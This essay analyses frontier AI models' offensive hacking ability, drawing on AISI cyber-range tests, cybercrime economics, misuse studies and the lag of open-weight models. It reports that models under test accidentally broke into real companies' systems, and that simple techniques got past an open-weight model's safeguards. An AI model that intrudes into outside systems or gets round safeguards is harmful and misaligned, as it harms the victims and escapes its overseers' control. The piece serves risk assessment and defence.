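The steps in a real attack vary in difficulty and depend on one another. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on this network, says that the attack chains together different kinds of skill. The results also show that the steps differ. AISI reported that the early Mythos Preview finished three runs in ten and completed 22 steps on average. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of its runs would average only about 18, so its failed runs evidently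 got further than the simple calculation predicts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. On the same assumptions, it should have finished about one run in five, but it had never finished one.

This suggests that a few hard steps were holding the models back. A model that learns to pass just one of them can go from never finishing to often finishing, which is closer to a change in kind. Smooth progress can produce a leap in outcomes, as the calculation shows, but we can't tell from the calculation whether it did so here.

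Dependence between the steps also changes how much completion rises when per-step success improves. At the extreme, a model either understands a network and passes every step or doesn't and fails them all, so raising per-step success from 90% to 98% raises completion only from 90% to 98%. If the steps are independent and equally difficult, the failure rate per step has to fall about twentyfold for completion of a long attack to rise from 10% to 90%. Whether or not the steps are independent, results that go from complete failure to complete success, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models on AISI's hardest network, are hard to explain by small gains.

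Attackers can also step in when the model fails. Suppose a person supervises the attack and rescues half of the model's failed steps. The weaker model then gets through 95% of steps and the better one 99%, so the chance of completing the whole attack rises from 19% to 72%, which is less than fourfold. The better an attacker's own people are at rescuing failed steps, the less the same improvement in the model helps.

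## Do test results carry over to defended networks?

Many companies employ people to detect intruders and remove them, but few published tests of AI models include anyone in that role. AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, come closest to testing a complete attack. A model on a range has to plan, link many steps and recover when something fails, all without human help. In April the best model finished AISI's easier range less than half the time, and by November two models were finishing a much harder one in every completed run. Neither range had a security team, so it is unclear how well the models would do on a monitored network.

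AISI already knew about this gap. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the institute was building its own ranges partly because simpler hacking exercises represent defensive monitoring poorly.

### The ranges with a weak route built in

In AISI's test "The Last Ones", a model attacks a weakly defended company network in 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking it over completely. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Models start with access to the network, and AISI deliberately left a weak route for them to find.

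Newer models got much further through the range than older ones. AISI's paper on the range reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 1.7 steps on average with 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8 steps with the same allowance and 16 with 100 million tokens. With the larger allowance, the early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version, which AISI tested later, finished it in 6. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens would probably do better.

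The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The early Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Of AISI's published range results, this result is the most relevant to Hendrycks's fear about water and power. The newer version did worse here than on the company network, but the two ranges are too different for this to be strong evidence that models know less about industrial systems.

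Both ranges were easier than most real networks because they had no active defenders and models weren't penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The results therefore don't show whether a model could break into a network without being detected. AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and it had already begun planning harder ones.

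### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps and published the test results on 1 December 2026. The designers worked out who might attack such a company and how, and experts then reviewed the security of the design. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as testing whether models can find and use a way through a network that has "no intentionally planted route to compromise".

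AISI tested three OpenAI models. The times and costs come from Constantin.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines mostly used that time, but a typical run took nearly three times as long. Some reports also contrasted the five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, which doesn't show how long skilled human attackers would need.

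GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so OpenAI's models went from solving none of the runs to all of them in about two months. The real gap may be smaller, because AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The success rate doesn't capture the next improvement, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved every run, but the newer model was 2.8 times as fast and cost 61% less.

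AISI was particularly struck by how the models worked. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes its finding that both Astra models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", which AISI had not seen before. The models formed guesses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired tools when needed. They couldn't download tools during the test because AISI had cut off internet access.

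This is the best reason in the Zero Energy results to expect the skill to carry over. A model that can investigate a network it doesn't understand has a better chance on the next one than a model that has memorised common set-ups, which might do well only on ranges that resemble them. AISI also said that the results meet the second condition of OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns new kinds of attack on "hardened targets".

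But people use "hardened" for very different levels of protection. In September, Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI then found that the same model could get through a network that others, including Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, call hardened. Both findings can be right, because Zero Energy's design is more careful than that of many real companies, but a company with very good security also has someone reading the alerts.

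### What the simulation left out

AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would get much less help. How soon attackers will have unrestricted models of this quality is a separate, important question.

A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords or other credentials, but AISI says they effectively started as if an attacker already had a foothold. This weakens the claim that the models broke in, because nobody knows whether they could have done so from outside. Models in "The Last Ones" also started with access, so neither range measures how often a model can break in from outside.

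A complete attack can't succeed more often than its first stage. If attackers get a foothold in one company out of twenty, a model that always succeeds from there will take over only one in twenty. But criminals can buy footholds, which often include a working login that the models in AISI's test didn't have. Ignoring this limit is therefore a serious mistake when the attacker is a spy who must get into one particular company, but a much smaller one when the attacker is a criminal who will target any company for which access is on sale.

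Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A larger network gives an attacker more openings but takes longer to explore. Real users can fall for tricks, reuse passwords and store them insecurely, but they can also report odd behavior to the IT department. On balance, the lack of users probably made the test harder for the models, although nobody has measured this.

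Another limit is that all 23 successes were on one network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve of its runs, so we can be 95% confident that the model would solve that network at least 78% of the time. Those runs are much weaker evidence about other networks. If only one in twenty networks built to this standard had a route that these models could find, AISI would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of building such a network by accident. That is unlikely, but it can't be ruled out. Only tests on other networks would reduce this uncertainty.

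AISI tells readers to treat its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", a phrase quoted at the top of Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026). The reasoning is that a test shows only what a model did under one set of conditions, and that the same model could do more with a bigger budget, better tools or a skilled person helping it. This is a good argument about the models' abilities, but it doesn't give a floor for their success against defended networks, because the absence of defenders made the test easier.

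The NCSC cautions that the results don't prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". Because of the words "reliably" and "any", even someone who thinks the models could get into half of all hardened organisations could agree. The agency also says, more worryingly, that the latest models could perhaps compromise "a proportion" of British company networks. This is just as hard to dispute, because the proportion could be 2% or 60%, and any estimate of the rise in risk depends on that figure.

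### How quickly someone has to notice

The NCSC also expects that defenders could probably detect attacks like these, according to KBY Technologies. But detection would stop an attack only if defenders removed the intruder before it finished. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run that began at six on a Friday evening would end before half past nine on Saturday morning, so alerts that nobody read until Monday would come too late to stop it.

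A simple calculation shows how much the speed of the defenders matters. Suppose they find and remove half of all intruders within a time *h*, half of the remaining ones in the next *h*, and so on. An attack that takes a time *t* then has a chance of finishing of

0.5^(*t*/*h*)

The table applies this to the median times on Zero Energy, as if every run took exactly that long.

| Time in which defenders remove half of all intruders | GPT-6 Astra finishes | GPT-6.2 Astra finishes | Newer model's success as a multiple |
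|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 89% | 96% | 1.1 |
| 1 day | 29% | 64% | 2.2 |
| 8 hours | 2.5% | 26% | 11 |

The 11 days in the first row is the median time intruders had spent in a network before anyone noticed, according to Mandiant's review of 2024. The lack of a security team in AISI's test hardly matters if defenders are that slow, because nearly all the runs would have finished anyway, but it matters a great deal if they usually remove intruders within a working day.

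The last row also shows that tests on a range without defenders can miss progress. Both models solved every completed run, so they get the same score if only success counts. Against a fast team, the newer model would succeed about eleven times as often, but it would still fail about three times in four. The multiple is so large only because the older model would almost never succeed.

Real attacks won't follow this formula closely. Alarms depend more on what intruders do than on how long they take, and a person who has stayed hidden for 11 days has probably tried to be quiet. The models on Zero Energy had no human team to hide from. If they were much noisier than human intruders, defenders on a real network might notice them within minutes. A model that had to be careful would probably be slower, which would give defenders more time.

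Irregular's tests provide a little evidence about stealth, and it favours the defenders. On short tasks that each test one skill, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 100% to 94% at attacking simulated networks and by 100% to 85% at finding and exploiting flaws, but both scored about 50% at evading detection. Skill at hiding therefore hardly changed between GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, the first model that always did. However, Irregular did not include GPT-6.2 Astra in this comparison, and a model that can hide about half the time is already a problem for companies whose detection is poor.

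### Models that entered real systems by accident

Martin reported that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems during tests by their developers or others. Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Google's model got into three companies' systems, according to the Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, though OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

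These incidents were not misuse, because nobody had asked the models to attack those organisations. But they show that skills shown in tests sometimes work outside them, since the victims had real users and whatever defences they normally ran, which no range has fully reproduced. OpenAI's statement about Astra also suggests that a model didn't need to be able to solve Zero Energy to get into a real company.

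However, Martin adds that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. A competent human intruder could have done the same, so the incidents are better evidence of how weak some real systems are than of any new skill. A range with a carefully reviewed design, such as Zero Energy, can also be harder to break into than the systems of real organisations, which sometimes leave working passwords exposed.

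It is also impossible to calculate a success rate from these incidents, because the public heard about the tests in which a model got into a real system but not about those in which a model had the same opportunity and failed or didn't try. Four break-ins in ten tests with accidental internet access would be a much higher rate than four in ten thousand. It would also help to know how many of the victims noticed the intrusion before the developer told them.

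### A test with defenders in it

AISI plans to fill some of these gaps. The next version of Zero Energy will have separate starting points outside and inside the network, so it will measure how often models get in as well as what they do afterwards. In April AISI also said it would build ranges with active monitoring, real-time response by people or systems, and software that checks each computer for suspicious behaviour.

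Some companies use an AI defender instead. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes "dynamic" ranges, on which one AI system attacks while another defends. These are cheap to run many times, but they probably overstate how well the defender would do on a real network. An AI defender can shut down half of a range without anyone losing a day's sales, so Chismon's objection to automated defence doesn't apply there. A realistic test would have to count such a shutdown as a loss for the defender.

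The most useful experiment would run the same model on the same network with and without a security team. The team shouldn't know when an attack will come, and the testers should record when the team first notices something, when it has removed the intruder, and what the intruder had reached by then. Skilled people should also attack the network without AI, to show how much the model adds to what attackers can already do.

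Twelve runs were enough to tell a model that always fails from one that always succeeds. Results against defenders would probably be less clear-cut, and telling a 20% success rate from a 50% one takes about 40 runs of each kind. At $168 a run, 40 runs would cost less than $7,000 in model usage. Paying the defenders would cost more, because they might have to watch the network for around 600 hours.

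Even a very good range would be a guess at what real companies are like. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, accredited testers already attack banks' live systems with the banks' consent, and a similar scheme could use frontier models under close supervision. Banks have unusually good security, so the scheme would need to include ordinary firms too, ideally chosen at random from those willing to take part. If the models got into 3 of 100 such firms before anyone stopped them, and human testers with existing tools got into 2, the range results would have little bearing on the overall risk. If the models got into 40, their success rate would be twenty times that of the human testers, and losses could rise tenfold without ten times as many attacks.

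## Was skill what held attackers back?

In the early 2010s, criminals who had infected a thousand home computers could sell control of them for about $100 to $180, or 10 to 18 cents each. Such low prices support the argument that the difficulty of breaking in was never what limited cybercrime. If so, AI models that make breaking in cheaper will add little to the risk, because attackers still have to find victims worth the trouble, get paid, launder the money, trust their partners and stay out of prison.

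In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley set out to explain why most people ignore most security advice and come to no harm. He argued that an attacker who wants money needs the average gain from all attempts, including failures, to exceed the average cost, and that many attacks that work technically don't meet this condition. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Herley and Dinei Florêncio, gives an example. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

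Choosing profitable victims is hard. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and that an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it, according to figures Herley cites.

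### Stolen passwords and money mules

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that the main obstacle for password thieves was getting paid. A thief with a stolen bank password can transfer money, but the bank can usually reverse the transfer. The thief therefore needs a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a way that nobody can reverse.

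Suppose a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes $9,000 back from the mule. The thief's $8,100 has therefore come from the mule, who will not be much use again. Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco report that found up to 10,000 times as many stolen logins as the available mules could handle. At that ratio, a tool that steals passwords ten times as fast adds almost nothing to the thieves' income.

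In five thefts from small organisations, the thieves took or tried to take about $5 million altogether, and banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of it. The cases come from one journalist's blog, so the 80% recovery rate may not be typical. The low price of stolen logins also suggests that emptying an account was the difficult part. Sellers asked at most about 5% of the account's balance.

This research is old, and it concerns American consumers' bank accounts. Ransomware gangs have since avoided the mule problem, because their victims send the payment themselves, in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse it. Ransoms grew once getting paid became easier, which supports the economists' reasoning. But that growth also shows that a limit can disappear without much warning. In 2014 Herley mentioned ransomware only briefly, as a possible strategy that worked best on people without good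 backups.

### The most that free break-ins could add

If AI makes part of an operation free, and that part was a share *s* of the total cost, the same budget pays for 1/(1 − *s*) times as many operations. If breaking in is 30% of the cost, making it free allows at most 1.43 times as many operations. A tenfold rise would require AI to eliminate 90% of the cost.

One reply is that AI will also help attackers with tasks other than breaking in. The next table uses an invented budget for an attack: 30% for breaking in, 10% for choosing victims, 10% for sorting stolen data, 20% for negotiating and 30% for laundering money.

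| What AI makes free | Share of cost removed | Operations on the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 30% | 1.43 times |
| Also choosing victims | 40% | 1.67 times |
| Also sorting stolen data | 50% | 2 times |
| Also negotiating | 70% | 3.3 times |

Even if four of the five tasks were free, the gang could mount only 3.3 times as many attacks. To reach ten times, it would also have to cut its laundering costs by two-thirds. But taking over a task adds more attacks when AI has already taken over others. If AI took over only the negotiating, the gang could mount 25% more attacks. If AI had already taken over the three tasks before it, free negotiating would add another 67%. A long period in which AI makes little difference to the number of attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will never make a large one.

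The calculation assumes a fixed budget, but a profitable gang can reinvest its profits. Such a gang is more likely to run short of something money can't quickly buy, such as launderers it trusts. If its launderers can handle only ten ransoms a month, free break-ins may not add any paid ransoms, and even 1.43 is too high. But the calculation also leaves out any improvement in the success rate and any victims who become worth attacking because attacks are cheaper, both of which could push the increase in losses above 1.43.

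### Which limits AI might loosen

The economists' reasoning also gives good reason to worry. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, another of Herley's papers, distinguishes attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach, such as mass emails, from attacks that take effort for each victim. The second kind are often more convincing but reach far fewer people. A model that can research a stranger or hold a conversation for a few cents could turn many attacks of the second kind into the first. For example, finding out the names of a million people's dogs at one cent each would cost $10,000.

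Cheaper attempts also make it easier to choose victims. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, an attacker who needed one success in 20 attempts now needs only one in 200. A trait used to identify profitable victims then has to be only 50 times as common among them as among all potential targets, rather than 500 times.

Something similar applies to scams. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that the absurd story in these emails is useful because it puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes less time on long conversations with people who will never pay. A scammer who uses a model to handle the conversations has less reason to put anyone off, and can tell a more believable story and answer everyone who replies.

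Much of the other work in cybercrime is dull. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, a 2020 paper by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on eleven interviews with people who ran booters, which are services that knock websites or rival gamers offline for a fee. It also draws on an archive of 25 online criminal communities. The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious maintenance. Good server managers were scarce, and a booter could quickly lose its reputation and customers when one left. Forum moderators often earned around $20 a month.

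Customers of these services didn't need to know how to hack. Researchers from the same group wrote in *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, on their blog Light Blue Touchpaper, that renting had allowed the skill barrier "to reduce to near zero". This weakens the case that AI will open up cybercrime by removing the need for skill, at least for the kinds of crime that people can already rent. But AI agents are fairly good at managing servers and answering customers' complaints, so AI may help these businesses more by doing this boring work than by hacking.

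The need to trust partners also holds attackers back, and AI could reduce it. Criminals often cheat one another, and the victims can't sue. An attacker who uses models to do the work of several partners has to trust fewer people, but will probably still need someone to launder the money.

AI does less to reduce the fear of arrest. A person who attacks through a commercial model leaves records with the developer, which police may be able to obtain. Florêncio and Herley called prosecution extremely rare, so this fear probably does little to restrain experienced criminals in countries that don't pursue them. It may matter more to people who have never attempted an attack, the group AI is supposed to draw into cybercrime.

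States often hold back from destructive attacks for political reasons. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. The group evidently had the skill to get in, but it did not shut the networks down. Better models don't change a government's reasons for restraint unless they make attacks harder to trace. Governments show much less restraint about spying, and a spy agency with more stolen files than its analysts can read would benefit from a model that can read and sort them.

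### What criminals say to one another about AI

The best evidence on ordinary criminals comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), which draws on the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums. They used keywords to pick out 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They read 3,203 closely, and one of them went through more than 20,000 others. They later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

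The researchers use two terms for how far AI might change cybercrime. In a "Stand-Alone Complex", one person runs what used to take a gang, with AI agents doing most of the work. In "vibercrime", AI helps with coding and routine tasks, but the business stays much the same. They found something closer to vibercrime.

AI coding tools saved skilled people some time on ordinary programming, but beginners got little out of them and did better with ready-made scripts. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability. They concluded that coding was not what had limited the growth of criminal businesses.

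AI made more difference to businesses that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. But AI also tended to draw away the people these businesses relied on. Website owners who used AI to produce more pages were trying to make up for income they had lost partly because Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead.

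In 2026, the use of Claude for general programming spread quickly on the forums. Posters often announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. This is almost exactly what the bottleneck argument predicts, since AI had made software easier to build without making customers easier to find. The researchers also found signs that agents were taking over some administrative chores, which they had hardly seen before. They advise policymakers not to panic and credit developers' safeguards with making misuse harder to scale up.

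Anyone can join these forums, so the study provides little evidence about closed ransomware gangs and none about states. The researchers answer that if AI had transformed hacking, somebody would be selling the tools on the forums. That is a fair point about tools people want to sell, but a gang with a real advantage might prefer to keep it secret. The data also end before OpenAI released Astra and before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in the autumn.

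### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic can see what people ask its models to do, which forum researchers can't. For the study of 832 banned accounts introduced earlier, Guru and colleagues started with accounts that Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had caught breaking its rules on cyber misuse. They kept those with enough detail to match the activity to the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques.

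Most of the people behind these 832 accounts wanted help with preparation. The most common use of Claude was to develop malware, which criminals can already buy, and 560 accounts (67.3%) did this. Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude to spread through a network after getting in.

Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of Claude to identify accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The rating adds up scores for how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. It doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise doesn't mean that the accounts did 1.7 times as much damage.

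According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic thinks the gap is small because AI now performs difficult steps for people who couldn't do them alone. That may well be right, but a beginner can also ask for help with 16 techniques and fail to make most of them work.

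Banned accounts are a biased sample of attackers because they exclude people who avoided detection, used other companies' models or ran open-weight models on their own machines. The sample probably also over-represents users who did a lot before Anthropic stopped them, because it includes only accounts with enough detail.

Better detection could explain the whole rise in risk ratings. There was about one higher-risk account for every two low-risk ones in the first half of the year, and about 1.3 for every low-risk one in the second half. If Anthropic had become 2.5 times better at catching higher-risk users, relative to low-risk ones, the ratio would have risen this much even if the users had not changed. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed, but they also saw more people with low or moderate skill asking for help inside live networks.

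The study has no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift. Nobody knows how many of the 560 would have bought or copied their malware if Claude had refused. ATT&CK also mostly lists technical steps, so a study built on it will tend to miss help with negotiating ransoms or laundering money, the tasks that matter most to the bottleneck argument.

### Can a novice now attack?

A controlled trial avoids the comparison problem by randomly assigning who can use AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND and that ran between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of the 157 participants could use AI models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest could not. Everyone attempted three practice attacks, each a chain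 of tasks.

Access to AI raised the completion rate for the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them.

The models may still have helped. Assuming half of the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on the 18-point gain would be up to 22 points either way. The true effect could then be anything from a slight loss to a gain of 40 points, so a trial of this size can't rule out a worrying effect, though it can rule out a huge one.

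The novices gained most on the first tasks in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going. That could add more new attackers than a small improvement at every step would, because people who give up in the first hour never become attackers. Refusals slowed some participants down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did had to ask at least three more times.

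A much larger comparison found the opposite about who benefits. Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a good deal from agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. But the company did not assign the agents at random, so the weak teams that used them may already have differed from those that didn't. RAND's trial is small, but its random assignment makes it better evidence of cause and effect.

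Both results may already be out of date. In April 2026, RAND's researchers gave the same practice attacks to Claude Code, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, running the publicly available Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real cyber knowledge, and the person in charge did little more than deal with stuck processes. In the earlier trial, people had eight hours and a chatbot, and nearly all of them failed the harder attacks.

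No novices took part, so this is not a second trial. But a novice with an agent only has to install it and let it run. They don't have to understand and apply advice, which people in the first trial struggled to do. The practice systems had known ways in and nobody defending them, so the result applies best to neglected systems, of which there are many. Lack of skill no longer seems to be much of an obstacle to attacking those.

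New attackers will still find it hard to get paid, and many will probably give up when they don't. But the bottleneck argument is about attackers' income, and a victim can lose a great deal even when the attacker earns nothing. If a beginner locks a hospital's files and then bungles the ransom demand, the hospital still loses access to its files. People who attack out of spite, curiosity or political conviction don't need to collect or launder money, so lack of skill may have been most of what held them back.

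## How soon do attackers get frontier capability?

The agent that solved RAND's practice attacks ran on models that anyone can buy, but OpenAI does not sell the public the unrestricted Astra models that got through Zero Energy. How much the Zero Energy result matters for next year's losses therefore depends on which misusers get an unrestricted model that capable, and when.

### The barriers and how well they work

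Developers try to prevent misuse in several ways. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations, and OpenAI vets people before giving them a more permissive version of a model. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, use separate programs called classifiers to detect misuse and sometimes block it, and search their records for accounts to ban. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk. In June the US government also temporarily ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, as Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

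Developers publish some figures on how well these barriers work. In September OpenAI reported that, in its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests for forbidden cyber help and Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly fivefold.

That figure covers only the model's own refusals. Classifiers and account bans should add further protection. But OpenAI chose the requests, and attackers may think of others. The percentage also doesn't measure how much harm the remaining 8.5% could do, since help with a program that criminals can already buy counts the same as help with a new exploit. A model that refused everything would score 100% but be useless to defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than the company wanted.

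The risk depends on how many people eventually get through, which a refusal rate doesn't measure directly. If every request had the same independent chance of getting through, a misuser would need 2.4 attempts on average at the old rate and about 12 at the new one. A persistent misuser would still succeed, but the extra suspicious requests would give the developer many more chances to notice and ban the account. Refusals and monitoring therefore work better together than either does alone.

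The protection also depends on which other models attackers can use. If OpenAI blocked all misuse of its models, attackers who switched to an unrestricted model five months behind would lose five months of progress but still have a capable model.

### How capability spreads

Attackers can get a capable model in four main ways, and the barriers work differently against each.

| Route | Delay behind the best closed models | Refusals and classifiers | Monitoring and bans |
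|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Some months | Users can remove them | None on private machines |
| Resold access | None behind models on public sale | Still in place | Weaker, because the reseller hides the user |
| Stolen model weights | None | The thief can remove them | None |
| A state's own model | Depends on the state | The state decides | The state decides |

Open-weight models are the best documented. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once a developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw the model or see who is using it. Often the model has few safeguards for an attacker to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the safety organisation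 SaferAI set.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Z.ai's next model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But AISI, which does not sell models, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also refused none of AISI's cyber tasks.

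Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first because of how good it thought the model was at finding and exploiting flaws. Such a restriction ends when the weights are released.

Resellers buy access to a company's model and sell it on, so the developer sees the reseller's account, not the attacker's. This weakens vetting and bans but leaves the model's refusals in place, and a reseller can't easily offer a model that the developer sells only to a few vetted customers. Stealing the model would bypass all of these limits. A model that its developer thinks is too dangerous to sell is an obvious target, and a state that stole one would probably keep quiet about it.

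States can also build their own systems. RUSI's commentary mentions that the Chinese security company 360 has reported significant progress with its own system for discovering vulnerabilities. The safeguards on American models and the wait for an open-weight model matter much less to a state with such a system.

### Four to seven months

To measure the lag, testers give an open-weight model the same tasks as older closed models, find the closed model with the most similar results, and count the months between the two releases. In July AISI did this with 70 short tasks, each covering a particular skill and attempted five times, and with its simulated networks, including "The Last Ones". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made its own comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*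 used Epoch AI's cyber index. The latest comparison, from December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | CAISI's cyber tests | 4 months |
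| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of the time | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | AISI's new simulated networks | 5 months |

The gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025, though in December AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held" since July. Epoch AI puts the average lag for AI capability in general at four months since January 2026. Hacking skill therefore seems to reach open-weight models about as fast as other skills do, or slightly more slowly.

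The NCSC used these results in its warning of 1 December. According to KBY Technologies, the agency expects open-weight models to reach cyber capability comparable to that of the Astra models during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months that the article attributes to AISI. AISI's own published range is four to seven months. With that lag, open-weight equivalents of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, would arrive between January and April 2027, and equivalents of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, between March and June. The forecast of "during 2027" is therefore cautious and would still be correct if the lag doubled.

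Some earlier forecasts underestimated how quickly open-weight models would catch up. In the spring, Fox wrote in *5 Takes on Mythos* that they would probably need one to two years to match Mythos Preview. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, and AISI found it level with Mythos 5, which is slightly better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers had expected such models to be widely available within six to twelve months, and that forecast looks right so far.

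At the rate of progress AISI measured, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to a little over half as long as those the best models can handle. If the lag stays steady, attackers with open-weight models get the same growth in task length some months later, so the danger still grows.

### Why the practical lag may be different

The result for Kimi K3.1 Pro is based on very few successful attacks. On the easier of the networks Martin reports results for, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither model got through Zero Energy. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so either model could be much better than the other.

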